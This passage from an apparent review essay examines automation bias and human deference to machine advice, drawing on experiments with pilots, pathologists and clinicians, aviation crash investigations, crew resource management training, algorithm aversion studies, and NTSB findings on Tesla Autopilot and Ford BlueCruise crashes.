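Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. An experiment by Victor Riley, which Gawron reviews, supports the finding about experts, since a third of the pilots in it kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

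The claim about training needs some qualification. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, the same kind of flying task, with six chances to make omission errors and six to make commission errors. Some students heard that they could verify the aid's directives, and others heard that they must. A third group also learned about these errors, why people make them and how to avoid them.

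| Instructions | Commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify the directives | 3.84 |
| You must verify the directives | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. There was no reliable effect from ordering people to verify without the explanation, displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen, or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

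Instruction did not prevent automation bias, as the review later concluded, but one kind of instruction did make students less likely to follow wrong directives. It did not help them notice problems when the aid gave no directive. The attentional account may explain the difference. A wrong directive gives a forewarned student a particular gauge to check. Without a directive, the student has to keep watching everything, and an earlier warning does not free up attention for that. These were students in a short experiment, so it is unknown whether the improvement would have lasted a week.

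### When checking is hard

In the 1993 experiment, people caught the failures when monitoring was their only task. But Rosbach and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that researchers have found automation bias even in people with a single task, so a doctor who deals with one patient at a time, without interruption, may still be prone to it.

Lyell and Coiera, who study decision support in medicine, offer an explanation based on verification complexity, which is how difficult it is to find out whether a recommendation is right. A person can check a gauge at a glance, but checking advice about a prescription may mean looking up the patient's kidney function and other medicines, then working out how they affect the dose. That can use up a person's attention even without a second task. In the formula at the start of this section, complexity increases the effort of checking and lowers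 the chance that a check will reveal the error, since the person may get the check wrong.

Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong advice from clinical decision support made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely.

Some advice is practically impossible to verify on the job. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated shares of tumour cells. Counting the cells one by one would have been more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work. The pathologists could only look again and form another impression, so telling them to "verify the AI's output" would not have given them a way to do it.

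### What time pressure does

Earlier findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. A deadline leaves less time to check advice, which should increase reliance, but hurried people may also ignore advice because reading and weighing it takes time.

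In the experiment, the pathologists judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown, both with and without the AI. The table shows the main results. Errors are in percentage points, so an estimate of 40% for an image with 30% tumour cells is an error of 10.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
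| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right first judgments given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Under time pressure, the pathologists moved closer to the AI's estimates. They did not abandon correct judgments more often than without time pressure, but when they abandoned one, their final estimates were further from the truth. The last row is weak evidence because it rests on only 19 cases per column and the errors varied widely.

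The extra reliance may have been reasonable, because the countdown made the pathologists' own estimates worse while the AI's stayed as good as before. The AI also seems to have reduced the effect of the deadline, since the average error rose by 1.7 points without the AI and by 0.5 with it, though this difference was not statistically significant. But the pathologists could not rely more on the AI's good estimates without also relying more on its bad ones.

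A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the time pressure of a busy laboratory, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Pathologists usually feel rushed because many cases are waiting, and they can choose which ones to hurry.

### Anchoring is a different problem

Anchoring, unlike automation bias, can affect someone who does check. A pathologist can examine an image carefully and still give an estimate closer to the AI's than they would have given without seeing it.

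Rosbach and colleagues measured the two separately. For automation bias, they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), experts gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice. In another 29, they switched from the wrong side to the correct one because of the AI's advice. By this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell.

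For anchoring, they used weights like those in the table above. The AI's estimate influenced the expert less when it was worse than the expert's own, but it still had some influence.

The two measures overlap, despite their different names. For example, two pathologists might assess an image with 15% tumour cells. One first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The other first estimates 8%, sees an AI estimate of 28% and settles on 18%. Both have moved ten points, halfway to the AI's estimate, but only the first has crossed the threshold and counts as a case of automation bias. The second counts as having resisted. Some of the 38 cases may therefore be only anchoring that happened near the threshold.

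Some experts may have crossed the threshold only because their estimates varied. The experts made their second estimates two weeks after the first, and people who repeat a difficult visual estimate seldom give exactly the same answer. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how many experts would have crossed the threshold anyway.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. People who have stopped checking could be persuaded or obliged to check, but people who are anchored may already be checking. For them, the more promising remedy is to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which a later section discusses.

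### Low trust, high acceptance

The pilots with the false fire alert didn't follow the rule they described. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found a similar gap between how much health workers trusted advice and what they did with it. The participants were 59 nurses and 9 physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short descriptions of invented patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act. They then learned whether it was right and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

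Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 of a point lower than right ones, after adjustment for other factors, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected about one in six right recommendations (112 of 680), if the 50 decisions they failed to record in time count as rejections.

The feedback did not make participants noticeably more cautious. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation. They accepted later wrong recommendations 51% of the time, although the cases differed and some may have been harder. Overall, participants accepted two-thirds of the advice from a system that was right less than half the time.

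Nurses can trust a recommendation less and still accept it. A nurse who would rate a convincing recommendation 5 and a doubtful one 4 may accept both, because 4 is still enough to act on. The form also allowed only a yes or no answer. Choudhury and colleagues point to an earlier study in which intensive-care clinicians adopted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected other parts or delayed acting, and the form could not record any of these responses. The ratings are also averages, so they don't prove that any particular nurse recognised an error and then accepted it.

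The figure of one half also makes the participants' overall performance sound worse than it was. They made the right decision in 66% of cases, while accepting all the advice would have been right in 48% and rejecting all of it in 52%. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to a useful degree.

It is hard to tell how much of this was harmful deference. Participants could check the advice only against the patient description and their own knowledge. Most were nurses, and the experiment was not designed to test how well they could diagnose on their own. If a nurse could not have known that a diagnosis was wrong, accepting it was an error but not an unreasonable one. The ratings give this reading some support, since those for right and wrong recommendations differed less in cases that participants found difficult. That result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and nobody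 verified that the participants were nurses and physicians.

Specialists in their own field can behave very differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with those of Küper and colleagues, who in 2025 studied 223 dermatologists classifying skin images with an AI. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgment. They could examine the images themselves and had years of practice doing so. The two experiments also differed in task, advice and design, so the contrast cannot show that expertise made the difference. How far experience protects readers of mammograms is covered in the section on choosing people.

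People also rely little on automation when they find the task easy. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students had to decide whether a character was a letter or a number while keeping a marker on target. They could hand the first task to an automated aid, but only 35% did so under normal conditions, compared with 50% when the workload was high. Ignoring the aid did little harm because the students could easily tell letters from numbers, but a dermatologist who ignores a good second opinion on a mole may do much more.

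## Deferring to a superior, an expert or a machine

Airlines have been training crews to challenge their captains for more than 40 years. How much of that training carries over to machines depends on why a person gives way. A first officer may go along with a captain's mistake because they believe the captain knows better, which is deference in the sense used so far. But the first officer may also know that the captain is wrong and say nothing, because contradicting a superior is embarrassing and could harm their career.

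People who follow a machine's advice mostly do so because the machine has usually been right, or because they assume it has. Unlike a superior, it can't promote or humiliate them. Human experts have track records too, but people also judge them by their titles, their manner and the reasons they give.

### Two crashes and the authority gradient

The authority gradient is the difference in status that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. The best-known example is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway in Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. The KLM captain ran the airline's 747 training and had recently examined his first officer on the aircraft. When he first moved the throttles forward, the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance yet, and the captain told him to ask for it. Air traffic control then gave them a route to fly after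 take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain started the take-off anyway, and this time the first officer did not object. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft, a Pan Am 747, was clear of the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, and nobody raised the matter again.

Spanish investigators named the take-off without clearance as the fundamental cause, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on misunderstandings over the radio. Nobody knows why the first officer stayed silent the second time. He may not have wanted to correct his examiner twice in a few minutes, or he may have thought they now had clearance.

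The same doubt applies to United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) describes how the landing gear came down with an unusual thump. The crew circled for about an hour while they checked the gear and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. They had some 7,000 pounds of fuel at about 17:38 and 5,000 at about 17:49, so they were burning roughly 200 pounds a minute and had about 25 minutes left. The plane crashed at about 18:15, and ten people died.

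The captain's two colleagues did mention the fuel. When he proposed staying up for another 15 minutes, the flight engineer answered that this would "really run us low on fuel", but then worked out the landing figures the captain wanted. Later the flight engineer warned that they were down to about 3,000 pounds of fuel. The captain said "Okay" and went on to discuss what they should do if the landing gear collapsed. Neither colleague told him that they had to land at once, and when the first officer finally said that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

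The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or failed to convey their concern to him.

### Seventy failures to monitor or challenge

Fifteen years later, the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) looked for patterns in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including Flight 173. It identified 302 crew errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

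First officers were responsible for 54 of these failures, flight engineers for six and captains for the other ten. The captains had no superior on board to fear, so rank cannot explain all of the failures.

Some kinds of error were much more likely than others to go unchallenged. The table shows the four most common kinds.

| Kind of error | Errors made | Unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 (15%) |
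| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 (68%) |

A first officer who notices a skipped checklist can point to a rule, but one who doubts a decision has to question the captain's judgment, which may look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Most of the unchallenged decisions (20 of 28) were also failures to act, such as not abandoning an approach. The NTSB points out that these failures offer no obvious moment to speak, and a first officer may keep waiting in the hope that the captain will correct the error. However, the same pattern would appear if bad decisions were harder to recognise than skipped checklists.

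The NTSB could not tell from its records whether a crew member had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. The study also cannot show how often juniors speak up, because a successful challenge would usually have prevented the accident and kept the flight out of the sample.

### How crews learn to speak up

Crew resource management (CRM) teaches teams to share information, monitor one another and challenge decisions. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace CRM to accidents such as Flight 173 and to a simulator study that linked a captain's leadership and communication style to the whole crew's performance.

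Trainers usually teach the challenge as a series of steps, so that a junior doesn't have to improvise under stress. One version has the acronym PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On Flight 173, the steps might have gone like this:

1. **State the concern.** The first officer says that 5,000 pounds of fuel will last about 25 minutes and asks when the captain plans to land.
2. **Propose an action.** If the answer is vague, the first officer says that they should start the approach now and asks the captain to agree.
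3. **Challenge the plan.** The first officer addresses the captain directly, says that continuing to circle is unsafe and insists on a reply.
4. **Take over.** If the captain still doesn't respond and the danger is immediate, the first officer takes control or calls for the approach.

The first step matters more than it may seem. The crew of Flight 173 exchanged several correct fuel figures in pounds, but the captain needed to know how many minutes of fuel they had left. The later steps make escalation a normal procedure, so a junior who escalates isn't insulting anyone.

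CRM also trains the person in charge to invite correction. In a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot says what they are about to do, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Current courses teach crews to expect errors from everyone. Shively and colleagues explain that pilots used to play down their mistakes because admitting them carried a professional and social penalty.

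For first officers to practise a challenge, somebody has to make a mistake, and in a simulator the captain may fly perfectly. The NTSB therefore suggested that the flying pilot should sometimes make an error on purpose. It conceded that this might teach bad habits, but thought the practice was worth the risk. (A later section discusses the same idea with machines in the captain's place.)

### Does the training work?

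The first courses were poorly received. According to Shively and colleagues, airlines borrowed much of the material from business schools, and pilots had their personalities and leadership styles assessed. The courses aimed to change attitudes, which were hard to measure and to carry over to the flight deck. Over the next two decades, airlines moved towards teaching specific behaviours that an instructor can observe in a simulator.

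Evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training have generally been favourable about its effects on trainees' attitudes and behaviour. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations and found that trainees mostly liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Neither review could establish that CRM prevents accidents. The NTSB also quotes a warning from the US Federal Aviation Administration that attitudes tend to return to their former level unless crews receive regular further training.

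It is hard to judge crew resource management (CRM) training from accident statistics, because airliners crash so rarely and so much else changes at the same time. According to the NTSB study, passenger deaths on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88. But when the study appeared in January 1994, the United States did not require CRM training and only some airlines had introduced it.

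*Human Factors* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office, covers 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, or about 17 accidents, the pilots had not applied the principles of crew resource management (CRM) correctly. This supports better training but doesn't show that it would have prevented the accidents, because in hindsight it is easy to find something the crew should have said.

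### Crews against individuals

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found no benefit from a second person in the experiment with 144 students described in the previous section, published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). If silence were the main problem with machines too, a colleague who felt free to speak should be a good safeguard. In each pair, the roles of pilot and co-pilot were assigned at random. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for monitoring the gauges and the map.

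In theory, pairs should have done much better. Across the experiment, the teams missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six. By the same reasoning, the number of wrong directives followed should have fallen from 3.25 out of six to about 1.8.

Fear of a superior probably doesn't explain this, since the two were fellow students with randomly assigned roles. Skitka had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to represent a real co-pilot's other duties, and these may have taken up their attention. Social loafing may also have contributed. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. The two students may also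 have relied on the same aid and stopped looking at the same moments, so that their errors were not independent. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In all of these cases, the co-pilot fails to notice the problem, so assertiveness training doesn't help. The parts of crew resource management (CRM) most likely to help with machines are therefore those about monitoring, such as confirming an action before a colleague carries it out, though even these work only if someone has enough time to check.

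### What changes when the adviser is a machine

People can challenge a machine without worrying about hurting its feelings, but they may still hesitate because their superiors often support its use. A junior doctor who overrides the hospital's software, for example, may have to explain this to the consultant who chose it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it socially rational for officials to rely on a system. If so, an organisation could reduce deference by changing how managers treat overrides, without changing the software or the staff.

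A machine's warnings may also be ignored, like those of a junior crew member. Shively and colleagues observe that fear won't stop automation from giving a warning, but that the person in charge may still not listen. The Danish dispatchers who neglected correct cardiac-arrest alerts resemble the captain of Flight 173 more than his first officer. They would benefit from the part of CRM that teaches captains to take warnings seriously, provided that the warnings are reliable enough.

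It is harder to get reasons from a machine than from a person. A captain can ask a flight engineer how he arrived at a figure, and the answer may expose a mistake. Shively and colleagues thought that automation would need to explain its suggestions, compare options and evaluate a pilot's own proposal before it could be a good teammate, and that the automation of the time typically could not. Even when software offers an explanation, it may not reflect how the software produced its output. Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A second program, LIME, marked the regions that had supposedly led to each classification, and these regions partly differed between networks. LIME only approximates a network's behaviour, so its explanation may not match how the network reached its classification.

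People may overestimate how much better human explanations are than an algorithm's output. According to *The Psychologist*, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that human decision-makers are often just as opaque as algorithms, and that we only believe we understand them better. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis may well be made up afterwards. Still, a colleague can answer follow-up questions about a particular patient, which is not possible when the only explanation is a mark on a scan.

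Lange pointed out that machines also show none of the hesitation that might warn a colleague. A first officer who says "I think we're clear" in a doubtful voice conveys uncertainty, which a recommendation on a screen doesn't. Designers can display a confidence score, but it helps only if it is accurate and the user pays attention to it.

Users' own confidence also affects whether they rely on an AI's suggestions or resist them, according to *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025). PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots with a partner. The experimenters varied only whether participants believed the partner was a person or a machine. Those who believed it was a machine were less confident in their own answers, and participants in general were more likely to change an answer when they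 felt unsure of it. A machine might therefore gain influence by making people doubt themselves, even if it has no rank. However, judging dots is very different from assessing a patient, and people with years of practice may be less prone to this self-doubt.

### How much weight advice gets

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people should generally move their own estimate halfway towards another person's, but typically move it only about 30% of the way.

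The cost of this depends on the adviser. Suppose that the two estimates have unrelated errors and no tendency to be too high or too low. If r is the adviser's average squared error divided by the person's own, and w is the weight of advice, then

squared error after advice ÷ squared error before = (1 − w)² + w²r

and the best weight is 1 ÷ (1 + r). For an equally good adviser, r is 1 and the best weight is 0.5, which halves the squared error. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.58, which is nearly as good. But if the adviser's typical error is half the person's own, r is 0.25 and the best weight is 0.8. That would reduce the squared error to 0.20, whereas a weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.51. A habit that does little harm among equals becomes expensive when the adviser is much better.

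Logg and colleagues tested whether people treat algorithms differently from human advisers. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. On average, participants moved their guesses 30% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to accept the advice completely.

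In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Given the choice, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. They chose before making any estimate, which may matter, because the people in the photograph experiment already had an answer and moved less than halfway from it toward the advice.

Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government. The tasks were the photograph and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.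 This looks more like overconfidence than aversion to algorithms. However, the test was small, with only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants first saw how well the model did on 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

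People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. In the four studies that made this comparison, seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it in all four, while seeing a human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

Seeing the model miss by 23 percentile points on average is a good reason to think less of it, but not to switch to a human forecaster who misses by 27. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts.

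The effect was weaker where the model outperformed the human forecasters by more. In two of the studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the human forecasters made almost twice the model's error. The published test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, found that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error shrinks or the human's grows.

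These results are compatible with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Even in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start out well disposed towards algorithms and lose trust when they see errors. At work, the person who investigates a false alarm sees the error, but a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. A radiologist can therefore become too suspicious of the software's marks while still trusting it too much when it marks nothing.

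People do not always stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The health workers studied by Choudhury and colleagues kept accepting wrong recommendations even though they got feedback after every case. They judged each recommendation separately, while Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole series. People may find it easier to reject an algorithm in general than to reject a plausible answer on the screen.

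### Human experts against algorithms

Most of the human advisers in Logg's experiments were ordinary participants, and beating a stranger's guess is a low bar. Recognised experts have more influence. Spatola (2023), in *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise*, compared the two kinds of expertise among decision-makers, and human expertise influenced their decisions more. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. They also point out the difficulty with such comparisons. Nobody knows how much weight a single expert deserves, so a preference for the doctor is not necessarily a mistake. (Horowitz and Kahn compared human and AI advice in an aircraft-identification task, which the section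 on choosing people describes.)

The form of the advice may matter as much as its source. In his 2026 article, Spatola also summarises his later research on systems that give direct answers instead of helping people think a problem through. People relied on these systems more over time, and that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding holds, an organisation that tests its staff in their first week with a new system will underestimate how much they defer to it a year later.

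## What transport accident investigations found

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours. Accident investigations cover people who had used a system for months or years and whose lives depended on it, and investigators often have recordings of the final seconds. The main weakness of these investigations is that they start from a disaster and work backwards.

### What "human error" means in an accident report

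The NTSB usually ends an investigation with three kinds of finding. The probable cause is its judgment of what led most directly to the accident, and does not assign legal blame. Contributing factors are conditions that made the accident more likely or worse. Recommendations propose ways to prevent similar accidents, and the NTSB addresses them to whoever could act on them, though it cannot force anyone to comply. A recommendation need not target the probable cause, so the NTSB may direct one to the carmaker even if the driver crashed because they looked away.

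Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which exposes them to hindsight bias. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes this as remembering more confidence in an outcome than one had beforehand. The falling airspeed looks impossible to miss to someone who knows that the aircraft stalled, but for the pilots it was one reading among many, and it had always been fine on their earlier flights.

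The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others object that investigators stop too early when they label the cause of an accident "human error". They argue that investigators who find an error should go on to ask why the action made sense to a competent person at the time.

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists three cases that support this objection. On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode.

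- In 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick planned a three-degree descent with the aircraft in the wrong mode, and almost landed three miles short.
- In 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. Someone caught the error, but only after the aircraft had dropped well below its planned path.
- In 1992, a crew approaching Strasbourg apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly four times as steep. The aircraft crashed.

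It would be accurate to blame the crew each time, but that would not explain why different crews kept making much the same mistake.

The label "human error" can also mislead in statistics. Sheridan and Nadler cite a 1984 estimate that human error accounts for 60 to 80% of accidents. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a decade, 60 from mechanical failure and 40 from human error. If engineers prevent 50 of the mechanical failures, human error will account for 40 of the remaining 50 accidents, or 80%, although nobody has become more careless.

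Accident files also omit the cases in which reliance did no harm. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), all of its earlier investigations of crashes with partly automated cars found inattention that stemmed from over-reliance. The same report cites a study of cars that require hands on the wheel, in which drivers let go long enough to trigger a warning once every 3.2 miles on average. Nearly all of those lapses must have ended safely. To work out how dangerous over-reliance is, researchers would need to know how many trips involved it, as well as how many crashes.

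Even the number of crashes is doubtful. Ford learned of one fatal crash described below two weeks after it happened, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum.

### Asiana 214

Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The crew were making a visual approach, which means that they judged their descent largely by looking at the runway. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which Gawron quotes, contains four failures:

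1. The crew mismanaged the descent.
2. The pilot flying switched off the automatic control of airspeed without meaning to.
3. The crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
4. When they realised that the aircraft was too low and too slow, they took too long to abandon the landing.

An airliner's autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the speed the pilots set. The pilot had switched this function off without meaning to, so he presumably expected it to keep the aircraft at a safe speed. The crew could have seen that it was not doing so from either the airspeed display or the view of the runway. Missing these signs was an omission error, much like those the students made in Skitka's flying task.

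Operators can easily miss that automation has stopped working. Sheridan and Nadler describe an incident off the coast of Florida in the 1990s, in which an Airbus A300 levelled off during its descent after its autothrottle had disengaged. The pilots apparently believed that the autothrottle was still controlling their speed. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set, and stalled. The only signs that the autothrottle was off were an indicator that had changed from green to amber and a button that was no longer lit. The NTSB noted that these signs did not attract attention, and pointed to other aircraft with warnings that pilots must silence.

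A similar failure had destroyed a Lockheed L-1011 in 1972. Its crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, so the aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. Most autopilots now flash or sound an alert when they disconnect, which helps because a complacent or busy pilot may not be looking at the right indicator.

The NTSB named five factors that contributed to the Asiana crash:

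- The autothrottle and autopilot systems were complex, and neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training described them adequately. This made it likelier that a pilot would be mistaken about which mode they were in.
- The crew did not follow standard practice in communicating about these systems.
- The pilot flying had too little training in visual approaches.
- An instructor on board did not supervise him adequately.
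- The crew were tired.

Most of these concern training or supervision. Even the one about complexity leaves open whether Boeing should have simplified the system or only explained it better. The authority gradient cannot explain the instructor's part in the accident, since he was the person best placed to correct the pilot flying. (The section on choosing people discusses Atlas Air 3591, a later crash that raised questions about hiring.)

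### From Williston to BlueCruise

Partly automated cars steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In May 2016, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. To check that drivers were engaged, Autopilot measured the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time.

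After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to detect whether drivers were engaged, and to stop their systems from working in unsuitable conditions. Ford was not one of the six because it did not yet make such a system, but its later BlueCruise system followed both recommendations to some extent. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on approved highways. The two BlueCruise crashes therefore show how these remedies worked in practice.

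On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver later said that he had often glanced at the car's screen for directions to a charging station, and the camera data support his account.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | For how long |
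|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 | Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | Screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

BlueCruise classed him as attentive throughout these five seconds. It issued a warning only when a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The driver had received two such warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact.

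The car did not brake either. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The separate emergency braking system did not react, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected a reaction at that speed, at night, with a stationary target. Ford had accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. This left the driver as the main protection against a stopped car, even though Ford let him take his hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph.

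The NTSB calculated that the driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had come upon it shortly before and swerved around it, which suggests that the Honda could be avoided. This is the experience of only one driver, but it is better evidence than an investigator's opinion, formed in hindsight, of what a careful driver would have done.

The NTSB also acknowledges that drivers don't expect a stopped car on a quiet highway at night. It cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Quick glances at the road are therefore least reliable where hazards are rare, which is also where drivers are most tempted to only glance.

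Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. It was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The car's camera system recorded the driver as looking straight ahead for the last five seconds, but a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver in the same position in the same model look at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

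It is hard to know how much the automation mattered in this crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, and the legal limit was 0.08. A drunk driver who was speeding and using a phone might well have crashed without BlueCruise. Shortly before, another driver had noticed the stopped vehicles and swerved around them, but lost control and hit the barriers. However, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped vehicles, instead of about five, and would probably have had time to react.

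### Why the recommendations concern design more than education

Both statements of probable cause begin with the driver's failure to respond. Yet the NTSB addressed all six of its new recommendations to Ford and the federal government, and none involves educating drivers. It recommended national guidelines, better crash data, tighter limits on speeding, and emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also recommended cameras that can detect repeated short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road ahead.

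The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, or in any of the crashes of such cars it had investigated earlier. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and shown in his contact with Ford that he understood BlueCruise.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The NTSB interviewed neither driver, and it acknowledges that it found no evidence of how well the Philadelphia driver knew the system. The owner's manual did not specifically say that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow down for stopped vehicles. The San Antonio driver may have known that he was supposed to watch the road but not what the car would do if he didn't, which education could have taught him.

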